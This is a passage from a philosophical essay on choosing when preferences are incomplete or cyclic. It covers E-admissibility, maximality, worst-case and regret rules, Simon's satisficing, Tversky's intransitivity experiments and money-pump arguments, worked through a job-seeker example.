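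The test also assumes that views in between George's and Tony's count. If only their own two views counted, the phased withdrawal would never be best, however close to 1 they scored it. Levi argues that every average of the two views preserves all the comparisons on which George and Tony agree, so what they agree on gives no reason to exclude any average. The job seeker's range includes every weight between 0.3 and 0.7, so she has already accepted the views in between.

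### Maximality's defenders

Sen thinks Levi was right to ask what a person should do while her ranking is still incomplete. Unlike Levi, he thinks she may choose any option as long as no other is better. Sen's rule, maximality, also requires less information than Levi's, E-admissibility. Someone who must save either an ancient city or a thousand lives may have no scores for the two outcomes and no range of weights. She can still apply maximality, but not E-admissibility. *Optimization and Beyond* leaves E-admissibility aside because the rule needs numerical scores and requires every average of two admissible views to be admissible too. The paper does agree with Levi that maximality is a poor guide to choice.

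Bradley defends maximality on grounds of consistency. E-admissibility violates expansion, which maximality satisfies. Someone following E-admissibility may choose C when the only other option is A, because C is better at low weights on achievement, and when the only other option is B, because C is better at high weights. But she may not choose C when all three are on offer. Bradley compares this to someone who would choose steak over fish and steak over chicken but rejects steak when the menu has all three.

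Levi accepts the violation. He says that choosing C over A commits her only to C being better on some view she accepts, not to thinking it the better job overall. The example supports him, because C beats A only at weights below 0.4, and at each of those weights B is better than both. So when B is added to the set, she loses her reason for choosing C over A. The diner's change of mind seems odd because nothing similar explains it.

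The statistician Peter Walley, who endorses maximality, suggests resolving the disagreement by letting a person randomise among her options in any proportions, since the maximal and E-admissible options then usually coincide. If we value a coin flip between A and B at the average of the two, it is worth 7 at every weight, so C is no longer maximal. Levi replies that few decisions offer every such lottery, and that if all did, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options.

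*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld, Levi and colleagues, shows that allowing lotteries does not always make the rules agree. In its example, three bets tie at one point on the boundary of the admissible probabilities. If the person excludes that point, one of the bets is never best, but no mixture of the other two beats it at every remaining probability. This does not affect the job seeker, whose range includes both its end points.

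The case against C seems strong for her because she has numerical weights, she could have included the value of balance in the scores, and C falls well short of 7. The case would be weaker if she had little confidence in her scores, since the rule would then remove C because of a single point.

### Rules that return a single answer

Even when E-admissibility removes C, she still has to choose between A and B. Some rules go further and reduce each job to one number, so she can compare any two jobs.

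| Job | Value at the middle weight | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| A-minus | 6.5 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The middle-weight rule scores each job using the weight at the centre of her range, 0.5. A and B both score 7, so the rule treats the gap in her ranking as a tie. If A offered even a tenth of a point more achievement, the rule would require her to take A.

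It also assumes that the middle of the range is special, but where the middle lies depends on how she writes the weights down, even if her views stay the same. If she thinks in terms of how many points of time a point of achievement is worth, her range runs from 3/7 to 7/3. Its midpoint corresponds to a weight of 0.58 on achievement, which favours A by 7.8 to 6.2. If she asks instead how many points of achievement a point of time is worth, the midpoint corresponds to a weight of 0.42 on achievement, and B wins by the same margin.

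The worst-case rule (gamma-maximin) scores each job by its lowest value at any admissible weight and picks the job with the highest score. C wins with 6, against 5 for A and B. Schervish and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which each of two bets is worth between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the probability, and a third option is worth 0.4 for certain. The worst-case rule selects the certain 0.4, E-admissibility allows either bet, and maximality allows all three options.

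The rule assumes extreme caution, which is not part of her preferences. It scores A as if achievement hardly mattered and B as if it mattered a great deal, although no single weight she accepts makes both true. Bradley also discusses a milder version, adapted from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which takes a weighted average of each job's worst and best values. Since A and B both range from 5 to 9, C wins only if the worst value gets more than three quarters of the weight.

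The worst-case rule also depends on where she sets the zero on her scales. If she adds 10 points to every job's achievement score, all the jobs gain the same amount at any given weight, so every comparison between them is unchanged. But A's worst value is now 8, B's is 12 and C's is 9, so the rule selects B instead of C. Someone who uses the rule therefore needs a meaningful zero for each good, which people seldom have for achievement or time with family.

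Levi reports a further worry of Walley's. Someone who judges bets by their worst case will refuse each of the $55 bets when it is offered alone, because it might lose $45, but the two together pay $10 whatever happens. Levi answers that a person who expects both offers should evaluate them as a pair.

The minimax-regret rule selects the job whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a job falls short of the best one available at a given weight. At a weight of 0.3, the best job is B, worth 9, so the regret for A is 9 − 5 = 4. At 0.7, the best job is A, and the regret for B is also 4. The regret for C is 3 at both ends of the range and 1 in the middle, so the rule selects C.

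Here she needs no zero point, since only differences at the same weight matter, but she needs to compare the sizes of shortfalls at different weights. Bradley notes in the rule's favour that it rejects the foolish bet on ten heads in a row.

Its weakness is that regret depends on which jobs are on offer. Without B, the best job at a weight of 0.3 is C, and the regret for A is only 1, while the regret for C at 0.7 is still 3. So she must take A when only A and C are on offer. By the same reasoning, she must take B when only B and C are on offer. With all three on offer, she must take C, even though she must reject it when only one of the others is available. These choices violate both contraction and expansion.

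Bradley doubts that any rule of this kind can do what people want it to do, because if a person's attitudes really conflict, there may be no single number that measures how good an option is for her overall. He concludes that maximality is a necessary but not sufficient condition on rational choice.

### Levi's second step

Levi also uses the worst case, but only to choose among options that have passed E-admissibility. He calls an option's lowest expected value its security level, and allows a person to take the E-admissible option whose security level is highest. C has the highest security level of the four jobs, but Levi's rule excludes it because it is not E-admissible. A and B both have a security level of 5, so the second step does not decide between them.

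If A's employer improved the offer to 13 on achievement, A's security level would rise to 5.3 and the second step would select it over B. The middle-weight rule would select it too, but Levi denies that the improved job is better than B or that she has become more certain about her weights. In his view, security is a secondary concern that she may, but need not, consider once her main values have failed to settle the choice, and other secondary concerns could serve instead. He firmly requires only that the option be E-admissible. In 1980 he had allowed maximality to replace this condition in certain special cases, but he withdrew the exception after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld.

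Walley permits the same use of security among the maximal options. This would select C, because it amounts to applying the worst-case rule to all of them. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin go further and require the worst-case rule in every choice. They point out that the rule ranks all the options in one order, so its choices are consistent from one set of options to another.

Levi's procedure violates contraction. When only A and C are on offer, both are E-admissible, and C has the higher security level, 6 against 5, so she must take C. When B is added, C is no longer E-admissible, and she may take A. Bradley objects to this more strongly than to the failure of expansion, and compares her to a diner who orders chicken and then, on hearing that the fish has run out, switches to steak.

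Levi argues that having B available changes which jobs are best on some view, and so which ones may be compared on security. This explains the switch, but it has a practical drawback, because a person who follows both steps cannot decide between A and C until she knows whether B is still available.

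## Satisficing: choosing an option that is good enough

The rules so far work on a complete list of options. A job seeker often has no such list, because offers arrive one at a time and an offer she turns down may be gone next week. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon modelled choice for people in this position. He argued that nobody has the knowledge or computing power that economic theory gives to "economic man", and that there was no evidence of people doing the required calculations in complicated choices. He proposed that people look for an option that is good enough, which economists now call satisficing.

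### Simon's procedure

In the simplest version, a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might count any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. This treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, although $25,000 is better. Simon's defence is that the seller may have to answer the first offer before the second arrives.

Simon extends the idea to people who care about several goods that have no common denominator. His example is someone comparing two jobs on salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. Such a person sets an aspiration level for each good, and an option is satisfactory only if it reaches all of them. The procedure is:

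1. Set a level *k*ᵢ for each good *i*.
2. Examine the next option, *x*, and find its score *x*ᵢ on each good.
3. If *x*ᵢ ≥ *k*ᵢ for every good, take *x* and stop.
4. Otherwise reject *x* and go back to step 2.
5. If satisfactory options prove hard to find, lower the levels or look for options of a new kind. If they prove easy to find, raise the levels.

Lowering the standard after repeated failures usually keeps the search from going on forever, because some option eventually passes. Simon thought that more persistent people would tend to widen the search before they lowered their standards. When he gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a large profit or ruin, they were very reluctant to keep to the choices he had offered and tried to invent safer ones.

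Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game could unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for a clearly winning line rather than the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions.

The five steps don't require deciding how many points of time make up for a lost point of achievement, so being unable to rank two jobs does not prevent a choice. If the person with the four job offers sets a minimum of 5 on each good, A and A-minus fail on time, B fails on achievement, and only C passes, so she chooses C without comparing A with B.

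However, the levels partly substitute for the missing comparison. Suppose she starts with a level of 8 on each good, so every job fails. If she lowers both levels together, C passes first, when they reach 6. If she lowers only the level for time, A and A-minus pass when it reaches 2, and if she lowers only the level for achievement, B does. Which job she gets depends on which standard she relaxes, and Simon's model has no rule for making that decision.

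*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an AI agent with moving aspiration levels. The agent aims for an expected total within a range instead of the highest total it can get. If the range runs from a minimum up to the highest attainable total, the agent begins as an ordinary satisficer. But the range can shrink as the agent acts, until its top is below the highest total still attainable. The agent then avoids maximising in some situations where a satisficer could maximise.

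### Three ideas with one name

"Satisficing" can mean a rule about when to stop searching, a way of choosing when goods cannot be compared, or the claim that a person may settle for less than the best even when she knows what the best is and could have it without sacrifice. An argument for one of these often does not support the others.

The stopping rule makes sense because looking further has drawbacks. Simon shows in an appendix that a house seller with full information should set her lowest acceptable price each day equal to the price she can expect if she refuses that day's offers and behaves optimally afterwards. Suppose she must sell within three days and each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $18,000 or $21,000. On the last day she must take whatever is offered, which is $17,000 on average. So on the second day she should accept $18,000 or $21,000 but refuse $12,000,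 which gives her $18,667 on average. She should therefore refuse $18,000 on the first day, although she should accept it on the second.

A seller who follows this rule is maximising, even though she may sell before the highest offer arrives. Simon argued that real sellers do not know the odds. They start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust it. This method is cruder, but it doesn't require information they lack.

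*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than sixty years of research. Satisficing usually does worse than optimising when people know the options and probabilities, but it can do very well when they don't. The job seeker often doesn't know what offers will come or how likely they are, so a good-enough rule may serve her better than a calculation based on invented odds.

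Someone who satisfices because goods do not compare may have no search costs, since all four offers may already be on her desk. The usual defence of her choice is that no job is best, so she can't be blamed for not taking the best one. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, argues that this does not show that she may aim for less than the best. If she takes A, she gives up ten points of time, but she may still want as much time as she can get. She accepts less of it because she also wants as much achievement as she can get. Tucker calls this motivated submaximization, choosing less of some good because something else counts against getting more of it.

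*We Are Optimizers* argues more generally that satisficing is not a separate kind of rationality. It claims that a suitably undemanding account of optimising can answer Simon's two complaints, that goods may be incommensurable and that finding the best option is too demanding for people. But whether or not we call her choice optimising, she still needs a way to choose between A, B and C.

### Whether a person may refuse the best

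The most controversial claim comes from the philosopher Michael Slote, who denies in his lectures *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* that rationality requires people to do the best they can for themselves. His examples include turning down a snack that would do one some good and selling a house for less than one could get.

Someone who settles for good enough in one matter is often trying to do best overall. Metapsychology's review of *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection edited by the philosopher Michael Byron, describes Kate, who declines a friend's chocolates after a good dinner because she "has had enough". She may be watching her weight or want to get back to work. The philosopher David Schmidtz calls this satisficing locally for the sake of a global optimum, since Kate gives up some enjoyment that evening to get more of what she wants overall.

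To exclude these explanations, Tucker defines satisficing narrowly. The person knows all her options and how they rank, and she chooses a worse one because it is good enough. She has no competing aim that favours it, and she isn't settling for it as a means to something else.

Philip Pettit, Byron and others have objected to satisficing in this sense. Tucker sets out the objection as two premises:

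- If one option is better than another, there is some reason to choose the better one.
- When there is a reason to choose one option over another, choosing the other is appropriate only if something counts against that reason.

The person in Tucker's definition has a reason to choose the better option and no competing reason, so her choice is inappropriate. Tucker thinks that Slote may accept both premises. In Slote's account, a moderate person has a standing reason to take the best option, but her not needing it counts against taking it.

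Tucker accepts the first premise and rejects the second. Some reasons, he says, require an action unless something outweighs them. The pain of surgery is a reason of this kind, since it would be wrong to undergo the pain for nothing. Other reasons may only justify an action, so a person can act on them but makes no mistake if she doesn't. Tucker suggests that the reason to improve one's life changes from the first kind to the second once a person is doing well. Below that level she is required to take an improvement if nothing counts against it, but above it she may decline.

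The moral philosopher Ben Bradley objects that satisficing permits choosing a worse option for no good reason. Tucker replies that there is a reason to choose the worse option too. If someone can have 9 million units of well-being or 9 million and one, the 9 million are an excellent reason to choose either. He compares this to Buridan's ass, whose reason for eating from one haystack is equally a reason for eating from the other.

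The comparison seems weak, because the haystacks explain the donkey's freedom only if neither is better. Everyone agrees that 9 million units are a reason to choose either option over misery, but the dispute is about the one extra unit, and the 9 million do not count against taking it. Tucker fairly complains that critics have assumed the second premise rather than argued for it. He claims only that there is so far no good argument for or against satisficing in his sense.

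A satisficer must also decide where "good enough" should begin. *When Enough Is Not Enough*, which discusses the same issue in ethics, rejects both Slote's minimum level of utility and Richard Chappell's limit on the burden a person must bear. It proposes instead that the ratio of the good a person does to the burden she bears should be high enough.

Much of the dispute disappears when the question is how to act on one's own preferences. If A and A-minus are both on offer, the person choosing among the four jobs knows that A gives her one more point of achievement and is no worse in any other way. If she wants that point, taking A-minus goes against her own preference. If she has enough achievement and doesn't want it, she is indifferent between the two jobs and should score them equally. Either way, she has no use for a rule that lets her take an option she likes less.

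An exception arises when every option has a better one. In Tucker's example, a genie grants a person any level of well-being she names, so no level is maximal. Roy Sorensen concludes that any choice she makes is irrational. Slote, Schmidtz and others think she may rationally name some very high level. That seems right, since every level she could name is lower than some other, and if she names none she gets nothing.

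### Satisficing within the maximal set

Suppose the person with the four jobs drops the separate levels and instead requires an overall value of at least 4.5 under every admissible weight. Even A-minus is always worth at least 4.7, so all four jobs pass. She may now take A-minus, although A is better and also available.

Raising the level does not solve the problem. At 4.8, A-minus fails, but a job with 11.5 on achievement and 2 on time would pass, even though A beats it. At 5, that job fails too, but if A's employer makes a new offer with 13 on achievement, A still passes even though the new offer beats it.

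Setting a separate level for each good can do worse. Suppose job D scores 4 on both goods, and she sets a level of 4 on each. If A, B and D are on offer, only D passes. Yet D is worth 4 whatever the weight, while A and B are never worth less than 5, so she strictly prefers either of them to D. If she could not bear a job that scores 2 on time, her scores would have to reflect that, and they don't.

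To fix this, she first removes every option that another available option beats, and then applies the levels. With an overall level of 4.5, she may take A, B or C. With a level of 5 on each good, she takes C. In the example with D, only A and B remain after the first step and both fail, so she has to lower one of her levels until A or B passes. If the levels are overall values that an option must reach under every weight, the order of the two steps doesn't matter, because any option that beats a passing option also passes.

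Engineers have built a related fix into software for choices with several objectives. *A mathematical basis for satisficing decision making* (Wierzbicki, 1982) turns aspiration levels into a function that scores every option, including those that meet every level. One simple function of this type takes an option's smallest surplus over the levels, which is negative if the option misses a level, and adds a small fraction of its total surplus. With levels of 10 for achievement and 2 for time, A and A-minus both pass, and both have a smallest surplus of 0. A scores higher because its total surplus is 2 and A-minus's is 1.

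This rules out any option that another equals or exceeds on every good, but it doesn't rule out D. With levels of 4, the smallest surplus is 0 for D and −2 for A, so the function still selects D. To rule D out, she has to use what she knows about the weights.

Sen's account of maximality covers part of what Simon described. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that a suitably general theory of maximising can allow for choices that must be made before judgement is complete. If a seller cannot rank today's offer against holding out for another, accepting is maximal, provided that none of her other options is better.

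We can also represent any satisficing rule with fixed levels as maximality applied to a cruder ranking, which places every option that passes above every option that fails and includes no other comparisons. If anything passes, the maximal options are exactly those that pass. The rule allows A-minus because this ranking leaves out her preference for A over A-minus.

A satisficer can accept worse jobs than she needs to and still pass the consistency tests from the theory of choice. Whether an option is good enough does not depend on what else is on offer, so if she always finds an option that is good enough, her choices satisfy WARP, the axiom that a person following maximality can violate.

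Someone who meets offers one at a time can make only a more limited repair, since she cannot remove an offer because of a better one she hasn't seen. But she can check each new offer against earlier ones that are still open. This check matters when she has separate levels, because she may have rejected A for its score on time and then be about to accept D.

The repaired rule is still more permissive than E-admissibility because it can select C, the worst-case choice. Someone persuaded by Levi's argument against C could apply her levels to A and B only. A level of 5 on each good would then rule out both jobs, and she would again have to decide which standard to relax.

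### Evidence from experiments

Observers can't easily tell from ordinary choices whether people satisfice, because they don't know which options a shopper looked at. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) addresses this problem with an experiment. New York University students chose among sums of money written out in words as additions and subtractions, so finding an option's value took effort. Each screen listed 10, 20 or 40 options, with either three or seven operations in each.

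In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and, on average, won $3.12 a round less than they could have, a shortfall of 17%. The miss rate was 7% with ten simple options and 65% with forty complicated ones.

In their second experiment, with 76 students, Caplin and colleagues tracked what each student selected as she searched. She could change her selection at any time, and the computer paid her according to what she had selected at a random moment, which she learned only afterwards. This gave her a reason to select each better option as soon as she found it. If students examine options one by one, each new selection should be worth at least as much as the last. For 68 of the 76 students, the selections fitted this pattern better than 95% of randomly simulated ones did.

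The researchers then estimated the value at which students stopped looking. For simple options it was $9.54 with ten on the screen and $15.54 with forty. For complicated options it was $6.36 and $10.84. Students kept searching below these levels and stopped above them in about 86% of observations with simple options and 78% with complicated ones, compared with 50% if they had stopped at random. The researchers estimated the levels from the same data they used to test the fit, which makes these percentages slightly too high.

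Two other explanations fit the students' behavior less well. One is that they stopped after a fixed time, but those who found a high value right away stopped early, and those who kept finding better options searched longer. The other is that they examined every option and made arithmetic errors. This seems unlikely because the errors would have to be implausibly large, and a model with such errors still predicted better results than students achieved on large, complicated screens.

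The experiment also bears on whether people set their levels optimally. In the researchers' model, the best level for an ordinary choice is the one at which the expected gain from examining another option equals the cost of examining it. If *u* is the level and *z* the unknown value of the next option, the condition is

expected value of max(*z* − *u*, 0) = cost of examining one option.

The number of options on the screen does not appear in this condition. Yet in the first experiment, the estimated level for simple options rose from $10.05 with ten on the screen to $16.38 with forty. Given how the researchers drew the values, and assuming that students cared only about expected money, the first level is optimal if the effort of examining an option is equivalent to losing about 32 cents, and the second if it is equivalent to losing about 6 cents. It is hard to see why reading the same kind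 of sum should take five times as much effort on a shorter list. The model also implies that levels should fall over time in the second experiment, where a selection was less likely to count the later it was made, but the researchers found no sign of this. They suggest that students used a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings, much as Simon proposed.

Satisficing may describe people's choices less well under a tight time limit, when their decision to stop seems to depend on how long they have searched as well as on what they have found.

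These students all wanted a single good, money, so their behaviour is evidence for satisficing as a way to stop searching, but not for how people choose between goods that cannot be compared. *A Satisficing Choice Model* comes closer to the job seeker's problem. It reports an experiment that recorded both how people searched among products with several attributes and what they chose. Like Simon's, its model requires a product to be acceptable on every attribute, so a strength on one cannot make up for a weakness on another. The results strongly supported the model. But a shopper who rejects a product for one bad attribute may still know exactly how she would trade that attribute against the others, so the experiment does not show that people satisfice because they have gaps in their preferences.

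## Intransitive and cyclic preferences

Maximality can leave a person with no option she may choose when her strict preferences form a cycle. The job seeker's range of weights rules out cycles, but someone who compares options in another way may have cyclic preferences.

### Gaps, ties and strict preferences

The job seeker prefers A to A-minus, although A and B form a gap and so do B and A-minus. This ranking doesn't violate transitivity, which implies nothing about how A compares with A-minus when each forms a gap with B. It looks intransitive only if we mistake the gaps for ties, since two ties would imply that A and A-minus are also tied.

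Indifference can violate transitivity, as with the cups of coffee that differ by a grain of sugar. In Luce's version, which Gustafsson retells, the cups have one, two or three lumps. The drinker can taste only the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between neighbouring cups but not between the two extremes. Maximality still lets her take two lumps or three, because she prefers no other cup to either.

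If she also wants to eat less sugar, she may prefer the smaller amount whenever she can't taste the difference. Then one lump beats two, two beats three, and three beats one. These strict preferences form a cycle in which every cup loses to another, so maximality permits none of them.

### How cycles arise

A rule that sounds fair, preferring whichever option is ahead on more goods, can also produce a cycle, for example among three options scored on three goods.

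| Option | First good | Second good | Third good |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Y is ahead of X on the second and third goods, X is ahead of Z on the first and second, and Z is ahead of Y on the first and third. So she prefers Y to X, X to Z and Z to Y, and the maximal set is empty. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle. If a third of voters rank three candidates in the order P, Q, R, a third in the order Q, R, P and a third in the order R, P, Q, then majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P.

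The rule ignores how far ahead an option is on each good. X leads Y by two points on the first good and trails by one point on each of the other two, so it loses under the rule by two goods to one. If the goods are weighted equally, all three options have the same total score.

Two goods are enough for a cycle if the person ignores small differences. Suppose a job seeker thinks achievement matters more than time but doesn't trust differences of a single point. She chooses on achievement when two jobs differ by more than a point on it, and on time otherwise. Three jobs score 12, 11 and 10 on achievement, and 2, 3 and 4 on time. She prefers the second job to the first and the third to the second, but the first to the third. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer with a similar rule, who hires the more intelligent of two applicants unless their IQ scores are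 within three points of each other, and then hires the more experienced one.

Tversky also worked out when comparing options good by good leads to intransitivity. Suppose a person prefers x to y when

φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) + … > 0,

where each function φ turns a lead on one good into an advantage, and an equal deficit into an equal disadvantage. If each φ simply multiplies the lead by a weight, this is the weighted score that the job seeker uses. Tversky proved that with three or more goods, such preferences are sure to be transitive only if every φ has that form. With two goods, the two functions must have the same shape, apart from a change of scale. The rule that counts goods is an extreme case, since every lead adds the same amount whatever its size.

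### Tversky's experiment and its retests

Tversky tested whether people choose this way by offering Harvard undergraduates five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, and each later one added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each card stated the prize in figures but showed the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some students to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last.

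Eight of 18 students showed this pattern in a screening session and came back for five weekly sessions, in which they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. One of them chose the first gamble over the second 75% of the time, the second over the third 85%, the third over the fourth 80% and the fourth over the fifth 85%, but chose the first over the fifth only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated transitivity because their majority choices formed a cycle, and Tversky found the violation statistically significant for five.

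In a second experiment, 15 of 36 students passed a similar screening and then chose between college applicants scored on intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Their choices were intransitive for about 31% of the sets of three applicants. Tversky estimated that the rate would have been 20% if the students had transitive preferences but sometimes chose inconsistently, and 30% if they ignored small differences in intellect.

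None of the students in the second experiment had noticed the cycles in their choices, and a few firmly denied that there could be any. One student who saw the results said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the threshold rule "a reasonable way to make choices" after hearing it explained. These reactions suggest that people can find a rule sensible without seeing that it leads to cycles.

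The statistics have been controversial ever since. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, point out that Tversky's analysis did not allow for differences in true preference order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered the data and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference. One difficulty is that a person's tastes may change between sessions. If she ranks three gambles in a different order on different days, as the three groups of voters do, her majority choices can form a cycle even though her preferences are transitive on each day. In three further tests of the threshold rule, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any version of it.

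Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed data from Tversky's gambles and four replications, with 116 participants in all. With an improved test, violations of transitivity were significant for three of Tversky's eight students. Across the five studies, a model that predicts intransitive choices fitted best for 34 people by one method and had strong support for 41 by another. A further 26 had taken part only in screening sessions, so their data could not be used. For most of the intransitive choosers, a model in which people weigh every difference, as in Tversky's formula, fitted better than one in which they ignore small differences. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) combines response times with choice frequencies and similarly finds that a substantial proportion of violations are genuine rather than noise.

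Some people have cyclic preferences, at least among options that an experimenter has designed to produce them. Tversky said that his experiments tested whether reliable intransitivity can occur, not whether preferences are intransitive in general.

### Choosing when nothing is maximal

One proposal for someone with cyclic preferences is to let her choose any option in the top cycle, the smallest group of available options such that no option outside the group beats any option in it. With X, Y and Z on offer, the top cycle contains all three. If she also has an option W that is worse than each of them, W is not in the top cycle.

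Ehlers and Sprumont (2008), in *Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules*, show that choosing the top cycle is consistent in the sense that a person who selects one option and rejects another never does the reverse on a different occasion. The person with the cycle chooses only Y from X and Y, and accepts both when Z is also available, so she never selects X while rejecting Y. Together with further simple conditions, this requirement leaves the top cycle as the only possible rule.

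The top cycle can permit too much. Suppose X-minus is the same as X but scores 2.5 on the first good. X beats X-minus, but X-minus beats Z, Z beats Y, and Y beats X. All four options belong to one cycle, so the rule allows her to take X-minus even though X is available, scores higher on the first good and is otherwise the same. Gustafsson considers an alternative, the uncovered-choice rule, which excludes an option if some rival beats it and everything it beats. This rule excludes X-minus, because X beats both X-minus and Z, but it excludes none of the others, so she may choose X, Y or Z.

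Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, instead treats intransitive choices as mistakes and proposes a rule for inferring the person's true preferences from them. This is more convincing for the coffee drinker than for the person who counts goods, who has applied her rule correctly.

Another response is to require only Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. It excludes X, Y and Z, and also the coffee drinker who prefers three lumps to one but is indifferent between one and two, and between two and three. Richard Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that this is the right condition for people whose preferences are incomplete. One reason is that a ranking satisfies it exactly when some complete and transitive ranking agrees with it. Another is that a complete ranking satisfies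 it only if it is transitive, so the condition is weaker than transitivity only for incomplete rankings.

In Bradley's example, a teacher has a range of likely scores for each of three students and treats overlapping ranges as no difference.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is ahead in maths and their English ranges overlap. The teacher ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is ahead in one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol, but Suzumura consistency does not.

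Maximality permits the teacher to pick Ann or Carol for a prize, because nobody beats Carol. Bradley objects that if Carol is level with Bob, and Bob is out because of Ann, then Carol should be out too. His rule, strong maximality, works by elimination:

1. Remove every option that another available option beats.
2. Remove every remaining option that is tied with one already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

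Here the first step removes Bob, the second removes Carol, and Ann wins. Bradley proves that for finite sets the rule always leaves something if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. So it does not help a person with a strict cycle, since the first step removes X, Y and Z together. It also leaves the coffee drinker with nothing, because removing the cup with one lump leads to the removal of the second and then the third. When preferences are transitive, the rule permits exactly the maximal options, so it would not narrow the job seeker's choice among A, B and C. (A related rule, dynamic strong maximality, applies to sequences of choices.)

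The example of the students is weaker than the proof. If Bob's English improved by a few points, Bob and Carol would still each be ahead in one subject, and the teacher would still rank them equally. A small improvement would break a tie, so this is a sign of a gap in the ranking, where neither student is better than the other and they aren't equal either. Once we record a gap instead of a tie, the teacher's ranking is transitive, and there is no reason to eliminate Carol along with Bob.

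### The money pump against cycles

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose the person who counts goods starts with Y. An exploiter offers her Z in exchange for Y, then X in exchange for Z, then Y in exchange for X and a small payment. She prefers what she gets each time, so she accepts all three offers. She ends up with Y less the payment, although she could have kept Y for nothing. This works only if she prefers Y to X enough to pay for the exchange. A 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes gave the first example, in which a department head keeps collecting $25 from someone with cyclic preferences over three academic posts.

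A person who knows all the offers in advance can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. She would accept the last offer, so taking X at the second offer would lead to Y-minus. She prefers Z to Y-minus, so she would keep Z. Her choice at the first offer is therefore between Y and Z, and she takes Z and stops there without paying.

In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a money pump that works on an agent who reasons backwards from her last choice. The exploiter repeats any offer she refuses, making up to three offers in all. But her reasoning depends on what she would do in situations she could reach only by choosing irrationally, and if she had done so, she might not trust herself to choose rationally later.

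Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove this weakness by having the exploiter ask for the payment first. The agent again starts with Y, and the offers stop as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | What she gets if she accepts | What she expects if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y-minus | X |
| 2 | X | Z |
| 3 | Z | Y |

At the third offer she would take Z, because she prefers it to Y. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with Z, so she would take X, which she prefers to Z. Refusing the first offer would then leave her with X, and she prefers Y-minus to X. So she pays immediately, although she could have kept Y for free by refusing all three offers.

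The argument needs to assume only that she stays rational after rational choices, and expects to. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. If it were also rational to refuse the second, she would expect to take Z at the third. But she prefers X to Z, so refusing the second offer is irrational, and she would take X instead. Since she prefers Y-minus to X, refusing the first offer is irrational too.

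The loss can be large. If each of her preferences would survive a price difference of one cent, the exploiter can repeat the cycle many times, charging one cent more for each offer than for the one after it. By the same reasoning, she pays more than a million dollars at the first offer. This takes about a hundred million offers, but Gustafsson holds that the size of the loss does not matter, because preferences that would force a person to act irrationally in even one possible situation are irrational, whether or not she ever meets an exploiter.

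Arif Ahmed suggests that she can protect herself by refusing any offer that might lead to an outcome she wouldn't choose from the full list of outcomes. Under the uncovered-choice rule, she would never choose Y-minus from that list, so she refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies that she still expects refusal to lead to X, and she prefers Y-minus to X, so the policy makes her act against her preference. He also constructs a money pump with chance events in which the policy permits both options at the first offer. These replies seem right if she chooses each time by comparing what she expects to get. Someone who could commit herself to refusing all three offers would keep Y, and the main remaining question is whether keeping such a commitment is rational.

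Another version of the argument doesn't require a sequence of offers. If she must choose from X, Y and Z together, she will prefer another of the three to whichever she takes. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, objects that preferences between pairs of options need not determine a choice among three. He uses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home only because turning it down to stay at home would look cowardly. If he is offered all three, he can happily go to Rome. This is a good defence of Maurice, whose reasons change with the alternatives, but a weaker defence of the person who counts goods, because Y is still ahead of X on two goods out of three when Z is added.

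### Intransitive preferences without a strict cycle

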